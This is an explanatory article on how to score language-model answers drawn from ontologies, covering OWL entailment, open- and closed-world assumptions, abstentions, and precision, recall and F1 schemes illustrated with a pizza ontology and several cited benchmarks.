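# Scoring ontology-grounded answers from language models, including abstentions when the context lacks the answer

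## Questions answered from an ontology, and the four counts

An ontology is a formal description of the classes in a domain, their relations, and the rules that hold among them. Biologists maintain the Gene Ontology for gene functions, and health services use SNOMED CT for clinical terms. Large language models answer questions about genes and diseases from what they absorbed in training, and some of their fluent answers are false. Developers therefore give a model all or part of an ontology and instruct it to answer from that material or say that the answer is not there. Measuring how well this works requires scoring the responses, including those in which the model declines to answer. The usual scores are accuracy, precision and recall, but they come from a simpler task, and applying them here requires decisions that can change the result considerably.

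### What an ontology contains

A common definition of an ontology is "a formal, explicit specification of a shared conceptualization". Peixoto, Silva and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ontology-driven context engineering for semantically-aware chatbot responses* that a conceptualization is an abstract model of a domain, "explicit" means its elements are clearly defined, and "formal" means a machine can process it.

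Many ontologies use OWL, the Web Ontology Language, a World Wide Web Consortium standard. *A Practical Guide to Building OWL Ontologies Using Protégé 5.5 and Plugins* (DeBellis, 2021) explains its parts in terms of sets. A class is a set, such as the set of all pizzas. An individual is a member of a set, such as one particular pizza. A relation, which OWL calls a "property", links an individual to another individual or to a value such as a number. For example, *hasTopping* links a pizza to its topping. An ontology can hold facts about individuals, such as that the pizza MargheritaPizza1 is a Margherita and has 263 calories. Its general rules are axioms, statements asserted by the ontology's author rather than inferred by a program.

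A reasoner is a program that checks whether the axioms are consistent with one another and derives what follows from them. In one of DeBellis's exercises, the learner creates a class of toppings that are both cheeses and vegetables, in an ontology whose axioms don't allow anything to be both. The reasoner marks the new class as one that can never have a member.

An ontology *entails* a statement when the statement must be true if everything in the ontology is true. Yang, Chen and Gao (2026), in *OA-RAG*, write this as O ⊨ α, where O is the ontology and α the statement. In their example, one axiom is that every graduate is a student, and another is that every student is affiliated with some department. Together they entail that every graduate is affiliated with some department, although neither axiom mentions both graduates and departments.

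People often confuse ontologies with knowledge graphs, and Peixoto and colleagues complain that the same confusion occurs in the research literature. *Knowledge Graphs* (2020), an introduction to the subject, defines a knowledge graph as a graph of data about the real world, whose nodes represent entities and whose edges represent relations between them. Each edge amounts to a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Alfred Hitchcock, director of, *Psycho*). Triples record single facts well, but a statement about every member of a class needs the greater expressiveness of an ontology or a set of rules. According to *A Knowledge Engineering Primer* (2023), a knowledge graph may also include an ontology as its schema, usually with few axioms, while most of the graph consists of individuals.

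Scoring answers from an ontology differs from scoring answers from a plain graph, where one can find the answer to a simple question by looking up an edge. The answer to a question about an ontology may follow from several axioms, none of which states it.

### Five statements about pizza

Pizza is the traditional teaching example. Horridge (2009), in *A Practical Guide To Building OWL Ontologies Using Protégé 4*, an earlier edition of the tutorial that DeBellis revised, traces it to a course at the University of Manchester. An invented fragment modelled on that ontology needs only five statements:

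| In words | In logical notation |
|---|---|
| Every Margherita is a pizza. | Margherita ⊑ Pizza |
| Every Margherita has a mozzarella topping. | Margherita ⊑ ∃hasTopping.Mozzarella |
| Every Margherita has a tomato topping. | Margherita ⊑ ∃hasTopping.Tomato |
| Mozzarella is a cheese topping. | Mozzarella ⊑ CheeseTopping |
| A cheesy pizza is any pizza with a cheese topping. | CheesyPizza ≡ Pizza ⊓ ∃hasTopping.CheeseTopping |

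The sign ⊑ reads "is a subclass of", ≡ "is the same class as", ⊓ "and", and ∃ "at least one".

Now put three questions to the fragment. *What toppings does a Margherita have?* The fragment states the answer: mozzarella and tomato.

No single line of the ontology answers the question "Is a Margherita a cheesy pizza?", but the answer can be inferred. A Margherita is a pizza with a mozzarella topping, and mozzarella is a cheese topping. Any pizza with a cheese topping belongs to the class of cheesy pizzas, so the answer is yes.

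The last step depends on the ≡ in the fifth line. DeBellis first has the learner write that axiom with ⊑, which means only that every cheesy pizza is a pizza with cheese on it. The question has no answer under that version, because it doesn't imply that a given pizza with cheese on it belongs to the class. Once the learner changes the axiom into a full definition, the reasoner moves every pizza with a cheese topping under CheesyPizza.

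The fragment neither states nor implies an answer to the question *How much does a Margherita cost?* OWL treats such missing information as unknown rather than false. But a language model was trained on many menus and can easily produce a plausible price.

The toppings question and the cheesy-pizza question are *answerable* from the fragment. The price question is *unanswerable*, even if the price is posted in the restaurant. An answer is *grounded* if the fragment states or implies it.

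### Three ways to give a model an ontology

The model's *context* is the material it receives along with the question. Developers supply an ontology as context in one of three ways, or a mixture of them.

One option is to put the whole text of the ontology into the prompt. Fitch and Kurtz (2026), in *Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata*, did this with an ontology that describes an archive of brain scans. Their models used the text to write a database query, and the result of the query was the answer. Although the models did not answer from the text directly, the experiment gives some idea of how much the form of the text matters. With the model, prompt and test questions fixed, accuracy across eight renderings of the same ontology ranged from 100% with the full text to 10% with the worst one. Readable names and explanatory comments mattered most.

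Comments in an ontology can support answers that its axioms do not. As Yang and colleagues point out, labels and comments have no effect on what an OWL ontology entails, and reasoners ignore them, but a language model reads them with the rest of the ontology. DeBellis's ontology, for example, describes the Margherita in a comment as "A pizza that only has Mozzarella and Tomato toppings". A model may fairly conclude from this comment that a Margherita has no ham, but a reasoner cannot, because the axioms at that stage require mozzarella and tomato without ruling out other toppings. Scorers must therefore decide beforehand whether comments count as part of the context.

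A large ontology may not fit into the prompt, and a smaller text can work better even when the whole ontology fits. *Enhancing Manufacturing Knowledge Access with LLMs and Context-aware Prompting* (2025) reports that models wrote better queries from a reduced ontology than from the fuller one, apparently because they could focus on the relevant concepts. The second way is therefore *retrieval*, in which a program selects the material that seems relevant to the question and gives the model only that. Retrieving material and having the model answer from it is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

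Retrieval programs differ in what they select. The one that Peixoto and colleagues built for a company's chatbot in the Brazilian financial sector matches words in the customer's message to classes in the ontology, then follows the ontology's structure outwards. In their example, a question about a wife should also retrieve the marriage and the husband, because being a wife depends on both. Sharma, Kumar and Li (2025), in *OG-RAG*, use an ontology to organise facts from ordinary documents into clusters, and retrieve a minimal set of clusters for each question. They report that this raised the recall of accurate facts by 55% and the correctness of responses by 40% across four models. Because the context in their system consists of facts from the documents, an answer can be well grounded in it without following from the ontology's axioms.

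A retrieval program can leave out lines needed to answer a question. Suppose it returns only the three lines of the pizza fragment that mention the Margherita. The model can still list the toppings, but it lacks the line that classifies mozzarella as a cheese and the definition of a cheesy pizza.

The third way is for the model to write a query, usually in SPARQL, which software runs on the ontology before returning the result to the model. In the system of Yang and colleagues, the model can request a description of a concept, search for concepts that meet some condition, or check a single statement. For the cheesy-pizza question, it would check whether Margherita is a subclass of CheesyPizza, and the reasoner would return "Entailed". The reasoner does the derivation, and the model only has to report the result. If the check fails, the result is "Not Entailed", and the prompt includes a warning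 that this does not mean "false". Fitch and Kurtz do not use a reasoner at this stage. Their software writes out the implied relationships as explicit triples while it builds the database, so an ordinary query can find them.

When the queries return nothing useful, OA-RAG instructs the model to answer from its own knowledge, which is sensible for a system that also has to answer general medical questions. But a model instructed to stay within the ontology should say that it has found no answer. This response is called an *abstention*, and it is what makes the scoring difficult.

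### Counting yes and no

Accuracy, precision and recall belong to yes/no classification, in which a program sorts cases into two classes and a trusted label gives the right class for each case. Imagine a program that looks at photographs of 50 pizzas and decides for each one whether it is cheesy. In truth 30 are cheesy and 20 are not. "Cheesy" is the positive class, and the results are as follows:

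| | Program answers "cheesy" | Program answers "not cheesy" |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheesy pizza** (30) | 24 true positives (TP) | 6 false negatives (FN) |
| **Other pizza** (20) | 8 false positives (FP) | 12 true negatives (TN) |

The word "positive" or "negative" refers to what the program answered, and "true" or "false" to whether it was right. A false positive is a pizza without cheese that the program took for a cheesy one, and a false negative is a cheesy pizza that it missed. Three formulas turn the counts into rates:

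- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) = 36/50 = 72%
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 24/32 = 75%
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 24/30 = 80%

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the program got right. Precision is the share of its "cheesy" verdicts that were correct, and recall is the share of the cheesy pizzas that it found. Neither is worth much alone, because a program that called every photograph cheesy would have 100% recall but 60% precision.

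The person doing the scoring chooses which class counts as positive. *Bayesian Youden index for algorithmic evaluation under class imbalance* (Darghan, Ruiz-Parra and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical classifiers, calls this choice arbitrary and dependent on context. But it does affect precision and recall. If "not cheesy" becomes the positive class, the 12 correct "not cheesy" verdicts become true positives. Precision falls to 12/18, or 67%, and recall to 12/20, or 60%. Accuracy stays at 72% because it counts both kinds of correct verdict. There is nothing else to choose, since each photograph has one of two true classes and receives one of two verdicts.

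### Right, wrong or silent

Asked for the toppings of a Margherita, a system that answers questions from an ontology can give the right ones, give wrong ones, or abstain. Most people would count the right answer as a true positive. A wrong answer, such as "mozzarella and ham", is harder to classify. It asserts something false, which suggests a false positive, but it also fails to give the available answer, which suggests a false negative. This could not happen in the photograph test, because a wrong "cheesy" and a missed cheesy pizza were always different photographs. An abstention also misses the available answer, but it asserts nothing false. If wrong answers and abstentions both count as false negatives, the score no longer distinguishes a system that invents toppings from one that is too cautious.

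Abstaining is the correct response to the price question, but whether it counts as a true negative or a true positive depends on what "positive" means. If "positive" means that the context holds an answer, the abstention is a true negative. If the test is meant to check whether the system notices missing answers, "positive" means that the answer is missing, and the abstention is a true positive.

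Researchers have handled these matters differently. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) keeps the four labels and counts both wrong answers to answerable questions and answers to unanswerable ones as false positives. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, and *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a benchmark on Arctic science, each use five counts. The meaning of "precision" also differs between such schemes. The survey defines an "abstention precision" that treats correct abstentions as successes, while *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* labels them true negatives.

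## Deciding whether the context contains the answer

Both the four-label and the five-count schemes first require deciding whether the context contains the answer to the question. With the pizza fragment, this is easy for questions about the toppings and the price. "Does a Margherita have olives?" is harder, because the fragment doesn't mention olives. One reader will conclude that a Margherita has none, and another that the question can't be answered from the fragment. Each reading follows an established convention, and the choice between them determines whether the response "no" is right.

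### Answerable means entailed

A question is answerable if the context entails an answer to it. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2024) give the standard definitions behind this test in *Can Large Language Models Understand DL-Lite Ontologies?* An interpretation specifies which individuals belong to each class and which relations hold between them. An interpretation that makes every axiom true is called a "model" of the ontology, which is unrelated to a language model. The ontology entails a statement if the statement is true in all of its models. For the pizza fragment, each model is like a possible kitchen in which all five statements are true.

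To label a yes/no question, one tests two statements. Take the question whether MargheritaPizza1, a particular pizza, has olives on it. Let α stand for "MargheritaPizza1 has an olive topping" and ¬α for its negation:

- If O ⊨ α, the question is answerable and the answer is yes.
- If O ⊨ ¬α, the question is answerable and the answer is no.
- If O entails neither, the question is unanswerable.

A "no" needs as much support as a "yes", because failing to prove that the pizza has olives does not prove that it has none. A question about Margheritas in general requires testing two statements, that every Margherita has olives and that no Margherita does.

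A question that asks for a value is answerable if the ontology entails a particular value. Suppose someone adds the axiom that every pizza has a price. The fragment then entails that a Margherita has a price, but it doesn't entail any particular price, so the price question remains unanswerable.

A reasoner can run these tests automatically. Wang and colleagues obtained many of their correct answers by loading ontologies into Protégé, an ontology editor, and using the HermiT reasoner to derive what follows from them.

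### Does a Margherita have olives?

All five statements of the fragment are true in a kitchen where every Margherita has only mozzarella and tomato, and also in one where every Margherita has olives as well. The fragment therefore entails neither "yes" nor "no". Under the *open-world assumption*, anything the ontology does not state or imply is unknown, so the correct response is that the fragment doesn't contain the answer.

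Under the *closed-world assumption*, anything the ontology does not state or imply is false. The fragment doesn't imply that a Margherita has olives, so the correct response is "no". People read railway timetables this way when they assume that no train leaves at a time that isn't listed. The survey *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) describes the open-world and closed-world assumptions as the two traditional ways to interpret a collection of positive facts. According to *Negative Statements Considered Useful* (2020), the open-world assumption has become the standard for knowledge bases on the web. OWL also follows it.

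An ontology's author can also make "no" the correct answer in an open world, by adding axioms that rule olives out:

| In words | In logical notation |
|---|---|
| A Margherita has only mozzarella and tomato toppings. | Margherita ⊑ ∀hasTopping.(Mozzarella ⊔ Tomato) |
| No olive topping is a mozzarella topping. | Olive ⊓ Mozzarella ⊑ ⊥ |
| No olive topping is a tomato topping. | Olive ⊓ Tomato ⊑ ⊥ |

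The sign ∀ means "only", ⊔ means "or", and ⊥ is the class with no members. Ontology engineers call the "only" statement a *closure axiom*. If a Margherita had an olive topping, that topping would have to be mozzarella or tomato by the closure axiom. No olive topping is either, so no Margherita has one.

The closure axiom alone would not be enough, because OWL allows two classes to share members, even classes as different as olives and tomatoes, unless an axiom forbids it. Without the last two lines, a topping could be both an olive and a tomato, and a Margherita could have that topping without violating the closure axiom. The closure axiom is still needed because the last two lines don't rule out olives as a third topping.

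The response "no" therefore gets a different score depending on the assumption and the axioms:

| Context | Assumption | Correct response | The response "no" is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five statements | Open world | Abstain | Wrong |
| Five statements | Closed world | No | Right |
| Five statements and the closure axiom | Open world | Abstain | Wrong |
| Five statements and the two olive axioms | Open world | Abstain | Wrong |
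| Five statements and all three new axioms | Open world | No | Right |

Comments can change the label too. A language model can answer the olive question from DeBellis's comment about the Margherita's toppings, but a reasoner can't. A scorer who takes labels from a reasoner but gives the language model the full text with comments will mark some sensible answers as wrong.

The choice between closed-world and open-world labels can change a score a lot. For example, a test might have 100 yes/no questions, of which 70 have answers that the ontology entails and 30 resemble the olive question. Two systems answer the 70 correctly, but on the other 30 the first says "no" and the second abstains. Closed-world labels give the first system 100% and the second 70%, while open-world labels reverse the scores.

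In a closed world, every yes/no question has an answer: "yes" if the ontology implies it, and "no" otherwise. Every abstention on such a question is therefore a false refusal, and a test made up of yes/no questions cannot show whether a system detects missing answers.

The closed-world assumption is especially risky when a program retrieves only part of the ontology, because closed-world labels depend on the material being complete. If the program returns just the three lines that mention the Margherita, the label for the cheesy-pizza question changes from "yes" to "unknown" in an open world, but to "no", which is false, in a closed world.

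Adding material can also overturn a closed-world "no". If someone later records that Margheritas have olives, the answer changes to "yes". Open-world answers are more stable, because an added axiom can make an unanswerable question answerable but cannot cancel an entailment that already holds.

### A university test with closed-world labels

Damiano and Orciuoli (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on OWL Lite Reasoning*, created a test of this kind. They wrote 53 questions about the Lehigh University Benchmark, an ontology of university life with 43 classes and 32 properties. Each question comes with a premise about an unnamed individual, such as "X is an undergraduate student", and takes one to three steps of inference to answer. A retrieval program gave the models parts of the ontology, and the models had to answer "yes" or "no" with an explanation. Accuracy across six models ranged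 from 64% for Llama 3.1 8B to 94% for Llama 4 Maverick.

The models' instructions included a closed-world assumption, which Damiano and Orciuoli describe as treating anything not explicitly stated in the ontology as false. Taken literally, this would make every inferred fact false, even though the test is about inference. They presumably meant the usual rule, which counts a statement as false only if the ontology neither states nor implies it.

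In one benchmark item, X is part of both Y and Z, and the question is whether Y is part of Z. The benchmark's answer is "No", but two of the models answered "yes", misusing the rule that "part of" is transitive. That rule would apply if X were part of Y and Y were part of Z, but the premise gives no link between Y and Z.

Under an open-world assumption, "no" is also wrong. If X is a research group, Y its department and Z the university, then X is part of both Y and Z, and Y is part of Z. If X is instead an institute that belongs jointly to two universities, Y and Z, then X is again part of both, but Y is not part of Z. Both cases satisfy the premises, so the question is unanswerable. Maverick's explanation came close to this conclusion with the remark that transitivity "does not directly answer this question". That remark would be the correct response in an open-world test, but this test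 required a yes or a no.

Other items with the answer "No" would need the same check. OWL Lite, the simplified form of OWL that Damiano and Orciuoli used, has no axiom for declaring two classes disjoint, so its ontologies offer few ways to prove a "no". Converting the published accuracies into open-world ones would require going through the questions one by one. They measure how well the models reason under a closed-world convention, and Damiano and Orciuoli leave to future work whether models can recognise that an ontology doesn't settle a matter.

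### Closing only part of the world

Neither assumption suits most real collections of data. *Negative Statements Considered Useful* points out that not every missing statement is false, but that treating them all as unknown isn't useful, since many are missing because they are false. A pizzeria's ontology may list every topping, since the kitchen works from it, but only some prices. The answer to the olive question is then "no", while a missing price remains unknown.

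A *local closed-world assumption* treats some relations as complete and leaves the others open. To apply it, the scorer needs to know where the data are complete. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* defines data as complete for a particular selection if they return the same result as an ideal database containing everything true. An ontology may be complete for "all toppings of the Margherita" but not for "all prices". A statement that the toppings are complete has much the same effect as a closure axiom, but it describes the data, whereas a closure axiom is part of the ontology and describes the pizzas.

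*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested whether language models can switch between these assumptions. In one example, a rule allows a software service to be deployed if it has passed its unit tests and has approval. The service has passed its tests, but the record contains nothing about approval. The model must decide whether the service may be deployed.

A program assigns the label by applying the rules to the stated facts until nothing new follows. If the queried statement is among the results, the label is "true". If the record contains an explicit denial of the statement, the label is "false". Otherwise, the label depends on the assumption in force. It is "unknown" in an open world and "false" in a closed one. In a locally closed world, it is "false" only if the prompt lists the statement's relation as complete.

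The benchmark has 320 such scenarios, each in three versions that differ only in the assumption stated in the prompt. In 192 of them, the correct answer changes with the assumption. Overall accuracy across six models ranged from 71% to nearly 100%, but the share of those 192 scenarios that a model answered correctly in all three versions ranged from 18% to 99%. Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 96% overall but got all three versions right in only 78% of those scenarios. A fixed baseline scored 70% overall but got none of the 192 right in all three versions.

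Most of the errors came from the local assumption. Mistral Medium correctly answered "unknown" every time the prompt did not list the queried relation as complete, but when the prompt did list it, the model gave the correct "false" only 57% of the time and often answered "unknown" instead. In a test of abstention, those "unknown" answers would be false refusals, even though they look cautious. Llama 4 Maverick made almost no errors, which suggests that the scenarios are clear and that a language model can do the task.

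### Complete for the scope of the question

In *ClosureBench*, the prompt states which relations are complete. Readers of ordinary documents usually have to work that out themselves, and *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models can do so. Every question in its benchmark, CROWN-QA, asks about something that the supplied text doesn't mention. Each question is labelled "certified negative" if the text justifies a "no", and "unknown" otherwise.

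The label depends on whether the evidence is complete for the scope it covers, S(E), and whether that scope includes everything the question asks about, S(q). The evidence justifies a "no" only if it is complete and S(q) ⊆ S(E). A full index of a conference's main track is complete, but it can't show that no paper in any track has a certain title. Similarly, a complete list of the cheeses on a Margherita doesn't show whether the pizza has olives.

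The larger part of the benchmark consists of 2,500 pairs of synthetic examples. The examples in each pair have the same question and facts, and differ only in how the source is described. In one pair, the question is whether an invented conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in the title, and the facts are three titles without that phrase. The label is certified negative when the titles come from the "master index" of the proceedings, and unknown when they come from a "highlights digest".

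In half of the pairs, the member labelled unknown has partial evidence, like the digest. In the other half it has evidence that is complete for the wrong scope. Min and colleagues also varied how the text conveys completeness:

- a plain statement, such as "this is the complete list";
- a paraphrase, such as "the official registry";
- only the type of source, as with the master index and the digest;
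- a misleading mention of a complete source that does not establish that the evidence on display is complete.

The experiment used three fairly small models, Qwen3.5-9B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma-4-12B, with seven prompts. The simplest prompt gave the two labels without explaining the rule. Others stated the rule, and some of these also asked for step-by-step reasoning, told the model to choose "unknown" when in doubt, or had it review its first answer. The last two asked for a short "certificate" describing the scope of the question, what the evidence covers, and whether that is enough, and one of them also asked for step-by-step reasoning.

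In the results below, a false "no" means the model gave a certified negative when the label was unknown, and a false "unknown" means it answered unknown when the label was a certified negative. A pair counts as correct only if the model gets both members right.

| Model and prompt | False "no" | False "unknown" | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no rule | 37.2% | 21.6% | 42.8% |
| Qwen, rule and reasoning | 27.9% | 4.4% | 68.1% |
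| Haiku, no rule | 40.8% | 11.8% | 47.6% |
| Haiku, rule and reasoning | 12.4% | 7.8% | 79.8% |
| Gemma, no rule | 76.0% | 0.9% | 23.2% |
| Gemma, rule and reasoning | 24.8% | 4.9% | 70.9% |

Without the rule, all three models erred more often towards an unjustified "no". The rule and step-by-step reasoning helped considerably, but telling a model to be cautious mostly replaced one kind of error with another. For Qwen, adding that instruction to the rule cut false "no" answers from 26.9% to 13.0% but raised false "unknown" answers from 13.2% to 30.6%.

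The models did worst when only the type of source showed whether the evidence was complete. With the four prompts that Min and colleagues analyse most closely, the models correctly labelled the complete member of such pairs 82% to 100% of the time, but the partial member at most 28% of the time. They usually treated a highlights digest as if it were a full index. The incorrect certificates are consistent with this, since for each model the first error was most often in the description of what the evidence covers.

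Some of the labels are open to dispute. The program that generated the examples assigned them, and Min and colleagues checked only a sample by hand. A careful person might doubt that "the master index lists these paper titles" means the index contains no others. But this doubt affects the complete members, where the models' answers mostly matched the labels. The models failed mainly on the partial members, such as a highlights digest, which is plainly not a full list.

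The same weakness appeared with real documents. Min and colleagues asked about two collections of conference papers and supplied both full indexes, one full index, or a selection of titles from both. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, the models correctly answered "unknown" at least 93% of the time when they had one full index. With the selection, Qwen did so 67% of the time, Haiku 28% and Gemma 3%. For drug labels, the partial text was an official summary with a notice that it does not include all the information needed to use the drug. With the same prompt, the three models correctly answered "unknown" 85% to 100% of the time.

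When testing answers from an ontology, it helps to state in the prompt which relations are complete. Otherwise a model may wrongly answer "no" because it misread the source, not because it reasoned poorly about the contents, and the score won't distinguish the two. Larger models may infer completeness more reliably, but the label still needs a stated basis.

### Ontologies that contradict themselves

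The entailment test fails altogether when the ontology is inconsistent. If someone adds to the pizza fragment with the closure axiom and the two olive axioms that MargheritaPizza1 is a Margherita with an olive topping, no model satisfies all of the statements. An ontology entails whatever is true in all of its models, so one with no models entails every statement, which logicians call *explosion*. It entails that a Margherita costs three euros and also that it costs a thousand. The test therefore counts every question as answerable and every answer as grounded.

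A similar problem can affect a single class in an otherwise consistent ontology. In DeBellis's exercise, the class of toppings that are both cheeses and vegetables cannot have any members. The ontology therefore entails both that all such toppings are spicy and that none of them are.

The obvious remedy is to run a reasoner and repair any contradictions before labelling the questions. Language models were a poor substitute for the reasoner, at least in 2024. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o small sets of axioms, some consistent and some not. Its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 94.5% on sets from one ontology but only 69.0% on sets from a more complex source.

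Where repair isn't practical, a *paraconsistent* logic can keep a contradiction from spreading. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, combine such a logic with a language model that judges individual statements. They ask the model separately whether it can verify a statement and whether it can refute it, and the two verdicts form a two-part truth value. Applied to a question about an ontology, the four combinations would give these labels:

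| Verified | Refuted | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Answerable, and the answer is yes |
| No | Yes | Answerable, and the answer is no |
| No | No | Unanswerable |
| Yes | Yes | Contradictory |

In the inconsistent pizza ontology, the recorded fact verifies that MargheritaPizza1 has olives, while the closure axiom and the olive axioms together refute it. The question of whether it has olives is therefore contradictory, but the price question is still unanswerable because nothing verifies or refutes any particular price.

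Allen and colleagues tested the two-part judgement on general knowledge, without a supplied ontology. They took 400 question-and-answer pairs from each of two benchmarks, GPQA and SimpleQA, and had six models judge whether each answer was correct, using both the two-part judgement and a single true-or-false verdict. They scored both methods by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the "true" and "false" classes. The two-part judgement counted as a verdict only if exactly one of its two parts was positive.

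On average, macro-F1 rose by 0.062, from about 0.60 to 0.67. Coverage, the share of questions that received a verdict, fell by 45.6 percentage points, from 100% to about 54%. The models both verified and refuted the same answer in about 30% of cases, and did neither in 11% to 20%, depending on the benchmark and model size.

That is a lot of questions to leave undecided for a modest gain, and the two scores are not quite comparable. The single verdict was scored on every question, while the two-part method was scored only on the questions where it reached a verdict. The questions it left out were probably harder, which would tend to raise its score. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in a longer version of the paper, defend the trade-off for fields such as medicine, where a wrong verdict does more harm than no verdict.

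The longer version also shows how the logic handles contradictions. The researchers built a knowledge base about medicines with some deliberately false rules, such as one stating that benzodiazepines are not addictive. From 228 statements, their program derived 712 more, including that Valium is not addictive, and GPT-4o judged them. The program found 92 contradictions, but these did not make every statement derivable, and conclusions that didn't depend on the false rules remained usable. However, the contradictions were between the rules and what GPT-4o had learned in training. To label grounded answers, the judge would have to verify and refute each statement using only the ontology.

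With that change, the method could identify the questions that need a person's attention. If the ontology both supports and refutes an answer, "yes", "no" and an abstention are all defensible, and a scorer can leave the question out or report it separately.

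## Sorting responses into true and false positives and negatives

Once each question is labelled answerable or unanswerable, a judge marks each response as right, wrong or an abstention. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule or another language model. Combining the question's label with the judge's mark gives five outcomes. The table illustrates them with questions about the Margherita and adds the results of two invented systems that were given the same 100 questions about an ontology, which holds the answers to 70 of them.

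| Outcome | Example | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable and right | "Its toppings are mozzarella and tomato" | 50 | 58 |
| Answerable and wrong | "Its toppings are mozzarella and ham" | 8 | 12 |
| Answerable and withheld | "The ontology doesn't give its toppings" | 12 | 0 |
| Unanswerable and withheld | "The ontology doesn't give its price" | 21 | 0 |
| Unanswerable and answered | "It costs nine euros" | 9 | 30 |

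An abstention on an answerable question is a false refusal. Any answer to an unanswerable question is an unsupported answer and can't be counted as right, because a right answer here must be grounded in the context.

The two systems could be the same language model with different instructions, where A may abstain and B must always answer. B guessed on the 12 answerable questions where A abstained, and got eight right and four wrong. It also invented answers to the 21 unanswerable questions where A abstained.

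B does better on the answerable questions, with 58 of 70 right (82.9%) against A's 50 (71.4%). Comparing them on these questions alone would be sensible if people only asked about things the ontology covers. But a test without unanswerable questions would not reveal that B makes up an answer whenever the ontology lacks one.

To use all 100 responses, researchers usually fold the five outcomes into the four labels of yes/no classification. "Positive" normally means that the system gives an answer. Three common schemes then agree about four of the outcomes and differ only on wrong answers to answerable questions:

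| Outcome | Wrong answer as false positive | Decision only | Wrong answer as false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable and right | TP | TP | TP |
| **Answerable and wrong** | **FP** | **TP** | **FN** |
| Answerable and withheld | FN | FN | FN |
| Unanswerable and withheld | TN | TN | TN |
| Unanswerable and answered | FP | FP | FP |

So the schemes disagree about only eight of System A's responses and 12 of System B's. That is enough to change most of the scores:

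| | Wrong answer as false positive | Decision only | Wrong answer as false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, A | 71% | 79% | 71% |
| Accuracy, B | 58% | 70% | 58% |
| Precision, A | 74.6% | 86.6% | 84.7% |
| Precision, B | 58.0% | 70.0% | 65.9% |
| Recall, A | 71.4% | 82.9% | 71.4% |
| Recall, B | 82.9% | 100% | 82.9% |

Recall in this table is always the number of true positives divided by the 70 answerable questions. When wrong answers count as false positives, this differs from the textbook formula, which leaves false positives out of the denominator.

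### Wrong answers as false positives

The scheme that counts every bad answer as a false positive comes from *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, which calls its table the Answerable-Unanswerable Confusion Matrix. System A has 8 + 9 = 17 false positives, so its precision, the share of its answers that are right, is 50/67, or 74.6%. Precision is the figure that matters to someone deciding whether to rely on an answer.

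The drawback is that a single count covers two different faults. A wrong answer to an answerable question suggests that the model misread the ontology or reasoned badly about it. An unsupported answer suggests that the model failed to notice that something was missing. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Worlds*, keep the scheme but split the false positives into FP_A, wrong answers to answerable questions, and FP_U, answers to unanswerable ones. Their formulas, with System A's counts, are:

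- Precision = TP / (TP + FP_A + FP_U) = 50 / (50 + 8 + 9) = 74.6%
- Recall = TP / (TP + FP_A + FN) = 50 / (50 + 8 + 12) = 71.4%
- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / N = (50 + 21) / 100 = 71%

The textbook formula for recall, TP / (TP + FN), omits FP_A. It would give System A 50/62, or 80.6%, and System B 58/58, or 100%, although B got 12 answerable questions wrong. Under that formula, a system could raise its recall by replacing its false refusals with guesses, even if the guesses were wrong. Adding FP_A to the denominator prevents this.

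It also means that a wrong answer counts against both precision and recall, which affects the F1 score, their harmonic mean. Combining the first two formulas gives

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + 2FP_A + FP_U + FN).

A wrong answer to an answerable question therefore counts twice as much as a false refusal or an unsupported answer. This can be justified because a wrong answer both misleads the user and fails to give the answer available in the context. But the factor of two comes from the F1 formula, and an application might need a different weight. For System A, F1 is 100/137, or 73.0%. If one of its false refusals became a wrong answer, F1 would fall to 100/138, or 72.5%, while accuracy would stay the same.

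Nguyen and colleagues needed these measures to test a method for deciding when a model should abstain. Their program asks the model the same question three more times, each time replacing the names in the question and the evidence with different invented ones. For example, a passage about Los Angeles becomes a passage about "Nova". The program then changes the names back in the new answers and keeps the original answer only if at least two of the three agree with it. A model that answers from memory instead of the evidence tends to fail this test because it has no memorized facts about the invented names.

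The method had higher F1 and accuracy than seven others, including direct prompting, on two question-answering benchmarks, HotpotQA and MIRAGE. This held for all three models tested (GPT-5.1, Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Small), but the gains over direct prompting were small. GPT-5.1's accuracy on HotpotQA, for example, rose from 93.2% to 93.9%.

The difference was much larger on the experiment's FaithEval questions, all of which had evidence that lacked the answer. GPT-5.1 abstained on 5.1% of them with direct prompting and 70.1% with the new method. Because none of the questions were answerable, there could be no true positives, so F1 was zero for every method and accuracy equaled the abstention rate.

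A program that always abstained would have scored 100% on FaithEval, so the system's 70.1% is impressive only because it abstained on just 0.5% of the MIRAGE questions. Another method, which scores whether the evidence is sufficient, did slightly better on FaithEval at 70.7%, but abstained on 49.6% of the MIRAGE questions.

Scoring answerable and unanswerable questions separately shows this trade-off. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* defines "answerable accuracy" as the share of answerable questions the model gets right, and "unanswerable accuracy" as the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstains. System A has an answerable accuracy of 71.4% and an unanswerable accuracy of 70%, while System B scores 82.9% and 0%.

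The same paper gives a real example from a multiple-choice test on South Indian classical music. The test supplied no context, and a question was unanswerable if the right option was missing from the list. With the standard prompt, GPT-4 Turbo had an answerable accuracy of 48.0% and an unanswerable accuracy of 32.8%. A prompt that severely warned it against wrong answers lowered answerable accuracy to 38.4% and raised unanswerable accuracy to 62.2%.

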